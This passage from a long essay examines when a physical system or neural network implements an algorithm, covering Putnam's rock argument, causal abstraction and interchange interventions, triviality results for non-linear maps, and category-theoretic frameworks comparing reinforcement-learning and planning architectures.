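Each repair changes how much the principle covers. The version based on paths applies to almost anything with a boundary, including candle flames, so knowing that it applies to something reveals little about that thing. The version based on steady states requires a statistical blanket, restricted flows across it, and more internal and active states than sensory ones. Researchers can check all of these conditions, so the claim that living cells meet them is falsifiable. But according to Aguilera and colleagues' results, many systems that persist do not meet them, so this version does not describe everything that exists.

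Isomura and colleagues' model is narrower still. It made a falsifiable prediction about how particular connections between neurons in a dish would change, but it predicts nothing about the rule-based planner. A researcher would have to write a separate generative model for the planner, and that model's failure would not count against the one for the neurons.

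## When a neural network implements a given algorithm

The delivery network and its lookup table have the same policy, so we have to examine their inner processes to tell whether either of them searches, combines concepts or uses a world model. Comparing those processes requires a rule for when a system implements an algorithm, and the most obvious rule is far too easy to satisfy.

### Putnam's rock

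*Computation in Context* (2024) calls this rule the simple mapping account. Someone groups a system's physical states into types and pairs each type with a state of an automaton. The system implements the automaton if its physical states follow one another as the automaton's states do.

In 1988 Putnam argued that, on roughly this account, every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. The argument relies mainly on the fact that such systems never return to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation from their surroundings keeps altering them.

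Suppose an automaton has four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. If it starts in A and changes once a minute, it goes through A, B, A, B in four minutes. Over the same four minutes, a rock passes through four collections of exact physical states, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, one for each minute. If we count "*s*₁ or *s*₃" as A and "*s*₂ or *s*₄" as B, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, over any stretch of time.

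The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, rocks and walls would have minds. Putnam, whose theory of pain had relied on automata, concluded that a theory of mind could not be based on computation.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock never repeats a state but denies that it implements the automaton. Putnam matched only one run of the automaton, but an implementation has to follow the automaton's rules reliably, even in circumstances that never arise. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock in the second minute, it might have gone from *s*₂ to something other than *s*₃, so being in B does not ensure that A comes next. Also, nothing in the rock corresponds to C or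 D, so it isn't true that the rock would have gone to D if it had been in C.

Chalmers goes on to show that a rock would pass if it contained a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through its states in a fixed order whatever happens around it. The dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it, and a mark on the surface would do. The states can then correspond as follows.

| Minute | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
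|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set it to 2, the rock would have gone through C, D, C, D. All four rules now hold reliably, and the same construction shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

Adding inputs makes the requirement stricter, because the system must then respond correctly to any input it receives. But a machine that gave the right outputs and kept a record of all its inputs would still qualify, because each possible record could be paired with the state that the automaton would reach after those inputs. The requirement would therefore add very little to correct behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises Chalmers's solution of using automata whose states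 have several components. The system must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules prescribe.

Other critics of Putnam would exclude "*s*₁ or *s*₃" because it is not a natural state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, but thinks the line must be objective if having a mind is a matter of fact. The same problem arises for neural networks.

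Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened with other inputs. The objection has some force for conscious experience, since it would be odd if state changes that never occur affected what someone feels. It has much less force for algorithms, because an algorithm prescribes what to do with every input, and many different algorithms can produce the same run.

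### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists now compare causal structures with a method called causal abstraction. They describe an algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from earlier ones. A neural network already has this form, with neurons as its variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing something in the network and making the matching change in the algorithm always lead to matching results:

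τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates changes to one into changes to the other.

The standard example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. For AA and BB the answer is yes, because both pairs match. It is also yes for AB and CD, because neither does, but no for AB and CC. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, while pigeons have not, and some researchers thought that it required a symbolic system. The natural algorithm has three steps:

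1. Set *r*₁ to "same" if the first pair match, and otherwise to "different".
2. Set *r*₂ in the same way for the second pair.
3. Answer "yes" if *r*₁ equals *r*₂, and otherwise "no".

A network can give correct answers without working like this. It might compute only *r*₁ and do the rest in one step, or carry the first object forward and make all the comparisons at the end. To test whether it follows the algorithm, researchers use an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value computed for one input with the value computed for another.

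| Input | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB | same | same | yes |
| CD, EF | different | different | yes |
| AA, BB with *r*₁ from CD, EF | different | same | no |

If the network implements the algorithm, some part of its internal activity plays the role of *r*₁. The researchers run the network on both inputs, copy that part from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. It should output "no", even though it outputs "yes" for each input on its own. Interchange intervention accuracy, or agreement for short, is the share of these swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing gives about 50%.

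### Finding the algorithm after a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on this task, using random lists of numbers as the objects. The network learned to answer perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. They then used a brute-force search to look for *r*₁ and *r*₂ in separate groups of neurons, but the best grouping it found in the first layer gave only 60% agreement.

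A much smaller network illustrates what can go wrong. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher assumes that *h*₁ stands for the first input, runs the network on (0, 1), and swaps in the value of *h*₁ from (1, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s, so it answers "true". The network has *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so it answers "false".

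The assumption was wrong because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. If the researcher rotates the hidden activity back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping the first coordinate and then reversing the researcher's rotation gives a total of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Nobody knew the right rotation for the same-or-different network, so Geiger and colleagues trained one. They left the network unchanged and adjusted the rotation to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicted. Agreement in the first layer rose to 100% on the data used to train the rotation. It reached only 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third.

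They also tried to identify the first object from the part that stood for *r*₁, and did no better than chance. The network therefore seems to represent the relation separately from the objects. This resembles the "mere implementation" of symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but here it arose through training.

The extra check mattered in a second experiment, where a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". The researchers found a part of the model's activity that perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But this part could be split almost perfectly into one piece for each word. The model was carrying both words forward, so the 100% agreement on the first test was misleading about what it stored.

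### A proof that any algorithm fits

A rotation is a mild way to redescribe a network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated. They proved a triviality result, which says that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
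2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activity.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in some language models but seems to hold in practice. The fifth limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so the theorem does not show that a delivery network is running WordStar.

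The proof is easiest to follow on the same-or-different task. Suppose every possible input has a number, with AA, BB as number 5 and CD, EF as number 8. In a layer with three neurons, the map relabels the activity that input *n* produces as (*n*, *n*, *n*). The first coordinate stands for *r*₁, the second stands for *r*₂, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, which is enough to determine the relation it stands for.

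Swapping *r*₁ as before gives (8, 5, 5), which no input produces by itself. The algorithm would answer "no", so the map pairs (8, 5, 5) with some unused activity from which the network also answers "no". The third condition guarantees that such activity exists. Some always remains unused, because there are uncountably many possible patterns of activity and the inputs and swaps involve only countably many. Repeating this for every combination in every layer produces perfect agreement.

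In this construction, the match between network and algorithm comes almost entirely from how the map is built. Its builder calculates what the algorithm would answer after each swap, then finds activity that makes the network give that answer. Putnam similarly paired the automaton's states with the rock's. But the new result is stronger, because the match includes what happens when someone changes the network's internal activity. The result applies even to a network with a separate neuron for each row of a lookup table, if the network has enough layers. Such a network would count as implementing a search if a search gave the same answers.

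### The experiments on random networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps, since a map can exist without anyone being able to find it. They repeated the same-or-different experiment, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network of up to ten layers. Agreement had fallen sharply in the third layer with rotations, but with the more flexible maps it was close to 100% in every layer, both for the three-step algorithm and for the one that computes only *r*₁. It exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

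The exception was the algorithm that carries the first object forward, for which agreement stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further tests indicated that the network contained the information but the map was too small to use it.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models, and a task in which the model must identify who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then chooses the other person.

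Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But the flexible maps achieved 100% agreement for models of every size when their weights were still random. Agreement was lower for the fully trained small models, which never learned the task, but still high enough that Sutter and colleagues counted the algorithm as aligned. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave it nearly perfect agreement at every stage, including before training. Agreement under linear maps, which include rotations, rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

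The theorem does not predict these results, because a random network can't do the task and so fails the fifth condition. The results show that a trained map can supply an ability that the network lacks. Geiger and colleagues had already seen a weaker version of this with rotations. In small random networks, no rotation gave better agreement than chance, but agreement rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. With enough random structure to search through, training can find a match to the algorithm even when the map is simple.

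One test did expose the maps. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data, agreement was low.

### Reasons for restricting the maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only some maps, but this restriction needs a justification other than avoiding the theorem. Otherwise it would be arbitrary, like declaring "*s*₁ or *s*₃" unnatural just because it makes a rock count as a computer.

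One reason to consider only linear maps is that each layer of a network starts by multiplying the previous layer's activity by weights, so it can easily use information that the previous layer represents linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, a strictly linear test would miss the representations in some small recurrent networks they describe, which store sequences non-linearly, using the direction of the activity for the symbol and its size for the position.

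Allowing only linear maps also raises a problem for a substrate-neutral theory. The reason for this restriction is how neural networks are built, so we can't use it to decide which maps to allow for a rule-based planner, whose states are expressions rather than vectors. A theory could have a neutral language and still need a different implementation relation for each kind of machine.

Another restriction limits how much of the computation the map itself can do. The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that Putnam's method would let the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on implement any computation, if step *N* corresponds to the number *N*. Such a map only lists the steps. One could therefore require that reading an answer off the system, using the map, be easier than computing it from scratch. This requirement applies to rocks, planners and networks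 alike. It also counts against the ten-layer maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, which were deeper than the three-layer network they were supposed to describe.

It is hard to decide how much work the map should be allowed to do. Researchers have argued for years about whether a powerful probe finds information in a network or learns the task itself. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

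### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and are inclined to count even an unrestricted match as implementation, because people can use it to control the system. If someone wants the network to act as though the first pair were different, the map specifies which change to make. They hold that a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation.

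One of their examples is a circuit that computes *r*₁ and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It never computes *r*₂, but an observer can work it out from the two results. If the answer is "yes", for example, *r*₂ must be the same as *r*₁. A suitable map therefore turns this circuit into the three-step algorithm, even though most people would say that the circuit solves the problem in a different way. Under that map, changing *r*₁ in the algorithm means rewriting two of the circuit's rules at once.

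They argue that one description is better than another if it better predicts what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. A map that works only for the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variations of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

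They also claim that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem were strikingly hard to find in practice, and that even multi-layered networks could not learn them. This is true only of the algorithm that carries the first object forward. For the other algorithms, the flexible maps could be learned quickly enough to reach near-perfect agreement, so we can't rely on such maps being hard to learn as a safeguard.

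Requiring a map to predict results on new inputs is the best-supported of these restrictions. An algorithm prescribes an answer for every input, so the claim that a network implements it covers untested inputs too. Researchers can fix a map using some inputs and then test it on swaps between others. A failure would refute the claim, as it did when researchers tested the language models on unfamiliar names. The result still depends on the range of inputs tested, since the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

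Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to two results that people usually welcome, Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators and Richens and Everitt's about causal world models. In all three, success at a task implies some structure inside the agent, with no limit on the map used to find it. If an unrestricted map makes it too easy to find an algorithm, the same objection applies to finding a world model.

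### Structure that survives relabelling

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to separate a system's own organisation from what observers add to it. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on structure that the system has regardless of how anyone describes it, and they propose two necessary conditions.

First, the structure must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they affect one another. For example, swapping the *x* and *y* axes doesn't change a triangle's angles, whereas which side of a coin is "heads" depends only on how we label it.

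The second condition is that the system's variables must constrain one another in a way that intervening on them reveals. Ma and Kanai's example is an attractor network, which settles into stored patterns. Suppose there are three on-off units, each of which pulls the others towards its own value. If all three are on and someone switches one off, the other two switch it back on. If someone switches two off, the third follows. A lookup table that reproduced the network's outputs would not respond like this, because its entries don't affect one another. The condition can therefore distinguish the network from the table, which Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence cannot do.

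Ma and Kanai also distinguish three kinds of choice in describing a system. The choice of labels is arbitrary. The scientist chooses the boundaries, variables and possible interventions, but these choices can be wrong if the resulting predictions fail. The third choice is how finely to describe the states, which they think the system's own dynamics can determine.

Effective information is one measure that could do so. It is the amount that a system's next state reveals about its present state when an experimenter sets the present state at random. Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. The effective information is about 0.81 bits. If the experimenter treats 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser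 description is therefore better by this measure, regardless of how the states are named.

This would help with the old problem of how finely to describe a mind, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem still applies. Its maps don't just rename neurons but define new variables, each of which may depend on a whole layer, and Ma and Kanai leave the choice of variables to the scientist. They acknowledge that nothing inside the system determines that choice, but reply that a bad one will predict effects that interventions fail to produce. However, the theorem's maps correctly predict the effect of every permitted swap, because they are built to. To exclude them, Ma and Kanai would need to limit a map's complexity or test it on new inputs, as everyone else does.

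Ma and Kanai's second condition, that variables constrain one another, could exclude networks in which signals travel only forwards. Later layers in such a network never affect earlier ones during a single pass, so the network could implement the three-step algorithm and still fail the condition. Ma and Kanai argue that without the condition, a lookup table would count as the same computation as any system whose outputs it matched. But a forward-only network that runs the three-step algorithm already differs from a lookup table in how it responds to internal changes, so this argument does not show that influence has to run both ways.

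### The unfolding argument

Theories that distinguish networks with loops from networks without them face a further objection from the study of consciousness. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig et al., 2019) criticises theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, especially integrated information theory, which requires the parts of a conscious system to affect one another in loops.

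Suppose a network has one unit that updates itself at each step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*w* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the new input and *w* is the weight of the unit's connection to itself. To process three inputs, the unit runs three times. An engineer can "unfold" it by building three units and connecting each to the next with weight *w*. The new network has no loops but gives the same output for every sequence of three inputs. The same method works for larger recurrent networks running for a limited time.

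Suppose a recurrent network produces all the reports and other behaviour that scientists rely on as evidence of consciousness. The unfolded version behaves identically. If a defender of the theory accepts that both are conscious, then loops are unnecessary and the theory is false. If the defender insists that only the recurrent network is conscious, no behavioural experiment could support that claim. *Falsification and consciousness* extends the problem to other theories whose predictions about consciousness can change while a system's reports stay the same.

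Interventions can distinguish the two networks. The recurrent unit uses the same connection at every step, so changing *w* alters both how the first step affects the second and how the second affects the third. The unfolded network has a separate connection for each effect, so an engineer can change one without changing the other. A claim about causal structure is therefore testable. The claim that a network computes *r*₁ is also testable if researchers restrict the map for a good reason and test it on new inputs.

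That does not successfully defend a theory of consciousness, because the interventions show only that one network has loops and the other does not. Both sides already accept this difference, and it doesn't show that loops matter to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues anticipate this reply, and argue that scientists can't treat internal activity as a sign of consciousness before they know which internal activity produces it. Ma and Kanai offer conditions that any computational theory of consciousness should meet, but leave open which structures are sufficient for consciousness.

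A theory of reasoning or agency is in a better position, because inner structure affects what a system can do next. If a fourth input arrives, the recurrent unit can run once more, whereas the unfolded network has no unit left to process it. Similarly, the planner can handle a bigger floor, while the lookup table has no rows for it. An engineer could add the missing unit or rows, but a theory that had identified the structure correctly would have predicted the need for them.

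## Category theory as a common language for agent architectures

A map from a network to an algorithm compares one system with one description. To compare whole families of agents, such as reinforcement learners and planners, researchers need a way to describe what the members of a family share and to translate between families. Several groups have tried to use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, for both.

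### Objects, arrows and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow. In a description of the delivery robot, the objects could be kinds of information, and the arrows could be steps that turn one kind into another:

observe: Image → Floor
decide: Floor → Action

Doing "observe" and then "decide" gives a composite arrow from images to actions, written decide ∘ observe. The reverse order has no composite, because "decide" produces an action and "observe" takes an image as input. Every object also has an identity arrow that changes nothing, and composing three arrows in sequence gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

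Acting and learning need more than one input. The symbol ⊗, which meant an outer product in Smolensky's networks, here just means "together with":

act: Floor ⊗ Action → Experience
learn: Memory ⊗ Experience → Memory

A functor translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves composition:

F(decide ∘ observe) = F(decide) ∘ F(observe)

One functor could translate "decide" into the planner's search, and another into the neural network's calculation. Any functor must translate "observe, then decide" as the translation of "observe" followed by the translation of "decide", so it can't let the decision depend on something in the image that "observe" left out.

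### Architectures and agents

In a working paper, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) use category theory to compare designs for artificial general intelligence. (Arbib and Ernest Manes had described "machines in a category" in the 1970s.) In their framework, an architecture has three layers. The syntax layer is a wiring diagram of the agent's parts, with each wire labeled by the type of information it carries. The knowledge layer lists the kinds of knowledge the agent may hold and the operations it may perform on them. The constraint layer records which wires carry knowledge and sets conditions that every concrete agent must meet.

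Two doctors can share a syntax and differ in their knowledge layers. Both observe a patient, choose a treatment and evaluate the result. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can conclude that an apparently single disease is really two. The other can only lower the estimated success rate, say from 80% to 60%. Two robots that walk to a café can share a knowledge layer and differ in syntax. They adjust their estimates by the same rule, but one treats traffic and weather as a single block, while the other handles them separately and corrects only the part that caused the error.

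A concrete agent is a pair of functors, *I* for the syntax and *J* for the knowledge layer, that map the architecture into a mathematical setting such as functions or probabilistic processes. The parts that handle knowledge must change it as specified in the knowledge layer, and the agent must satisfy every constraint.

A translation *F* from architecture A to architecture B lets us redescribe any agent of B in A's terms. In the redescribed agent, each part *X* of A does what *F*(*X*) does in the original agent, so *I*_A(*X*) = *I*_B(*F*(*X*)). The redescribed agent may still break A's constraints.

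An agent in this sense is a mathematical object. The framework doesn't specify when a physical robot or a set of trained weights carries out the functions that *I* and *J* pick out, so it still needs a separate implementation relation, one that excludes objects such as rocks.

### The reinforcement learning architecture

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. De los Riscos and colleagues model this using four types of information (states *S*, actions *A*, experiences *E* and learned parameters Θ) and three parts that connect them.

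| Part | Inputs and output | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | *S* ⊗ Θ → *A* | Chooses an action |
| Interaction | *S* ⊗ *A* → *E* | Produces an experience, which includes the reward |
| Update | Θ ⊗ *E* → Θ | Learns from the experience |

Many systems that adjust themselves fit this wiring, so the constraints have to single out reinforcement learning. The parameters must represent values, meaning expected future rewards, and the policy must be guided by them. The next experience may depend only on the present state and action. Finally, learning must aim at values that satisfy the Bellman equation:

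*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*r* + γ max(*a′*) *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* is the reward *r* plus the value of the best action *a′* in the next state *s′*, reduced by a factor γ because it comes later.

The simplest realisation stores the values in a table. On one fixed floor, the delivery robot would need an entry for each of its 3,900 combinations of state and action. Suppose the entry for going north from some square is 0.4. The robot goes north, gets no reward, and reaches a square where the best action has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, this gives a new estimate of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going north. If the robot corrects half of the error at each step, it changes the entry to 0.4 + ½(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.65 and leaves the other 3,899 entries unchanged. This method is called Q-learning.

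De los Riscos and colleagues conclude that the table satisfies all four constraints, since Q-learning converges to a solution of the Bellman equation under standard assumptions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But the agent they describe always takes the action with the highest value, so it might settle on the first route that works and never test a shorter one. Their conclusion follows only if the agent also does some exploration.

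The other realisation replaces the table with a small neural network that calculates each value from its weights, so learning now changes the weights. For example, a toy network might value "north" at *w* on one square and at *w* + *b* on another, with *w* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The knowledge layer prescribes a change only to the first value. Raising *w* to 0.65, to match the table, makes that change but also raises the value on the other square from 0.6 to 0.85, although the robot has learned nothing about that square.

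The network therefore fails the condition that its learning must match the knowledge layer exactly. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser condition that would only require some operation in the knowledge layer to explain what the network does, but they have not worked it out.

This is a serious gap in a theory meant to cover neural networks, because a network generalises by changing values for squares the robot has not visited. A looser condition would have to specify how close the match must be and over which inputs. Otherwise, it could become as easy to satisfy as one that allows any map from a network to an algorithm.

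### Causal models, schemas and AIXI

The same paper describes three more architectures. It lists conditions for causal reinforcement learning and AIXI but does not formalise them, and it leaves the conditions for schema-based learning to separate work.

| Architecture | Lasting knowledge | Main change from ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reinforcement learning | Policy parameters and a causal model | The agent can represent an action as an intervention on the model |
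| Schema-based learning | A collection of schemas and a memory | The agent can create, combine, refine and delete units of knowledge |
| AIXI | The full history and a weighted set of possible environments | The agent predicts from its whole history instead of a present state |

A causal learner has a part called "Do", which changes its causal model to reflect an action. In the earlier example of the warning light and the door lock, the agent could use "Do" to work out whether disconnecting the light affects the lock.

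A schema, such as one for recognising a door, is a reusable unit of knowledge that connects an input to an output. De los Riscos and colleagues get from causal to schema-based learning in five steps. They divide observations and decisions into components, allow many models instead of one, add specialised modules, add a memory of past experiences, and put a body between the raw signals and the mind. Learning changes only the schemas in use, which might stop new lessons from overwriting old ones. In a companion *Working Paper*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) translate each schema into a probabilistic model.

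AIXI has a simple wiring diagram and an elaborate knowledge layer. The wires carry only its history and its combined prediction. The knowledge layer contains the possible environments and their weights, which determine the prediction.

Translations between architectures show how much depends on the missing constraints. One can translate the causal architecture into the ordinary one by erasing the causal model and everything that acts on it. Reversing this translation redescribes any ordinary reinforcement learner as a causal learner with an empty causal model. The wiring allows this redescription, but the condition that the policy must make real use of causal knowledge rules it out. The paper states that condition only in words.

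### Placing the planner

De los Riscos and colleagues do not include a rule-based planner, but it fits easily:

search: Rules ⊗ Floor ⊗ Goal → Plan
first step: Plan → Action
interaction: Floor ⊗ Action → Floor

The planner has no update because it doesn't learn. The knowledge layer contains the rules, and the main constraint is that "search" must return a shortest plan that reaches the goal according to those rules.

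The delivery robot's lookup table fails this constraint. If an engineer changed the rules so that "north" moved the robot two squares, a correct search would return different plans, but the table's answers would not change. A much larger table, with rows for every set of rules, would pass, because the functor specifies only which function fills the "search" box, and a table can compute the same function as a search.

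One could split the box into smaller ones that propose a step, predict its result and compare routes. Lookup tables could fill those boxes too, but the system could still be planning, since a planner may well look up the effect of a single step. The framework can therefore distinguish search from retrieval if someone draws the diagram in enough detail, but it does not determine how much detail is enough.

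### What the framework proves

The definitions ensure that translations combine properly, so the architectures form a category. De los Riscos and colleagues also sketch a proof that agents can be carried back along any translation that preserves admissibility. Much of this result follows directly from the definition, since a translation counts as preserving admissibility only if the agents it carries back satisfy the constraints. The researchers have marked their section on the properties of architectures as deprecated and plan to rewrite it.

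An appendix states 17 theorems and a corollary without proofs, and the paper lists proving them as an immediate task. Some need little work because they hold in every category. For example, one states that the arrows into a component determine it up to relabelling. This result is not specific to minds, because it is a case of the Yoneda lemma, a standard result that applies equally to categories of shapes or numbers.

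Others need repair. In one theorem, a constraint-preserving translation from A to B turns every agent of A into an agent of B, which is the opposite direction from the redescription above. An ordinary reinforcement learner would then yield a causal one, even though nothing about the ordinary learner determines what the causal model should contain.

The results on expressivity rank architectures by whether one contains a faithful copy of another. According to the theorem, this ranking is a partial order, so two architectures that each contain a copy of the other should be equivalent. That does not hold for mathematical structures in general. For example, strings of the letters *a* and *b* are included in the strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and strings of all three letters can be encoded using only two by writing *a* as "a", *b* as "ba" and *c* as "bb". The two systems are still not equivalent,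 because one has two basic letters and the other has three. The example also suggests that containing a copy is a weak measure of power, since a clever code can fit a rich system into a plain one.

Another theorem is that some universal architecture contains all the others. A huge architecture that includes every part of every other seems to satisfy this, but it would not be a design for a mind. A further theorem is that every consistent architecture has a realisation. Without constraints, this is trivially true, because one can give every type a single possible value and have every part return it.

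The wiring language has a related problem. De los Riscos and colleagues use hypergraph categories, in which wires can merge as well as split. In these categories, copying *x* and then merging one copy with *y* must give the same result as merging *x* with *y* and then copying. With ordinary functions, the first gives (*x*, *m*) and the second gives (*m*, *m*), where *m* is the merged value, so *m* = *x*. The mirror image of the rule gives *m* = *y*, so any two values must be equal.

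Taken literally, a functor from the knowledge layer into ordinary functions allows only one possible table of values, and a similar argument covers probabilistic processes, so the paper's own example does not meet its definition. The flaw looks repairable, either by leaving merging out or by using relations instead of functions, because merging in relations can mean that two values must agree.

### Categorical cybernetics

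A rival approach models what happens inside the "update" box. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) describes processes that exchange information with both an environment and a controller, such as neural networks and games. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) apply this to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*. A forward pass turns the agent's parameters into a policy, and a backward pass turns experience into a correction to the parameters. Mathematicians call such a two-way process an optic.

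Their diagrams distinguish algorithms that look the same in the plain wiring. Q-learning calculates its target as if the robot will take the best action next, whereas SARSA uses the action the robot actually takes. In the earlier example, suppose the robot explores by taking an action valued at 0.2 instead of the best one, valued at 1. Q-learning's target is still 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but SARSA's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the diagram for SARSA, the same policy appears twice, while the diagram for Q-learning has one policy for acting and another, used only in the calculation, that always picks the best action.

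Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also report that improving the values amounts to composing with an optic, but improving the policy does not, because it has to compare the values of different actions. Textbooks treat the two steps as similar, and few people would notice the difference from a description in words.

The approach also has gaps. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto give examples of the Bellman step but no general definition. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) adds that continuous time is a serious challenge, because combining arrows naturally describes a sequence of separate steps.

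### Deriving the design of a network

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single algebraic theory of all neural network architectures. The theory is meant to connect the constraints a network should satisfy with the calculations that implement it.

Suppose a layer takes two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and returns *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ and *cx*₁ + *dx*₂. If swapping the input pixels must swap the outputs, then *a* = *d* and *b* = *c*, so the layer has two free weights instead of four. Engineers call this weight sharing, and here it follows from the constraint. Constraints based on symmetry like this one already had a theory, called geometric deep learning. Gavranović and colleagues extend it to operations that nobody can undo, such as reading a list:

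*f*(empty list) = *r*₀
*f*(item *h* followed by list *t*) = *r*₁(*h*, *f*(*t*))

If *r*₀ is 0 and *r*₁ adds its inputs, *f* is an ordinary program that sums a list. If *r*₁ is a trained layer, *f* is a recurrent neural network that uses the same weights for every item. The same equations describe both the symbolic program and the neural network, and an engineer can use them to wire the network. They describe only how each system processes a list, not whether it has goals or plans, or knows anything.

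The 2024 paper is a position paper that presents some of its largest claims as hypotheses. Later work has supplied theorems for parts of the programme. Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, proves that, for a broad class of generalised symmetries, networks with one hidden layer that respect the symmetries can approximate continuous functions that also respect them. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) builds networks from logical theories. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) derives a logic from one organised family of networks and explicitly does not offer a logic of all networks. These narrower results are easier to check than a claim about every architecture.

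### What a fully expressive language can claim

If a language can describe every architecture, we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has a description in that language. Even a thermostat has a wiring diagram. The language also doesn't require the features that other theories associate with minds. It can describe the ordinary reinforcement learning architecture, which has no separate world model. Composition in a category joins processes rather than concepts, so a lookup table can be an arrow and combine with other arrows even though no thoughts are combined.

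Carnap would have judged such a language by its usefulness, and its main use here is to make comparisons exact. Describing causal reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning with a causal model added leaves the details vague, whereas a formal translation between the two must specify where every wire and operation goes. Readers can then see what the translation loses and which constraints fail, and a computer could check this if the constraints were fully formal.

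The comparison by de los Riscos and colleagues is still informal. In their summary, they rate support for continual learning as "limited" in ordinary reinforcement learning, "partial" in the causal version and "architectural" in schema-based learning. They could have given these ratings without category theory. They acknowledge that they need proofs to show that the framework is "not merely a descriptive language".

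These ratings also need to be tested experimentally. A large network can store separate skills in different weights even if its diagram has one wire for all the parameters. If such a network forgot no more of its old skills than a schema-based agent did, the difference between their diagrams would predict little about forgetting. De los Riscos and colleagues plan to add environments and measurements so that researchers can test claims like this.

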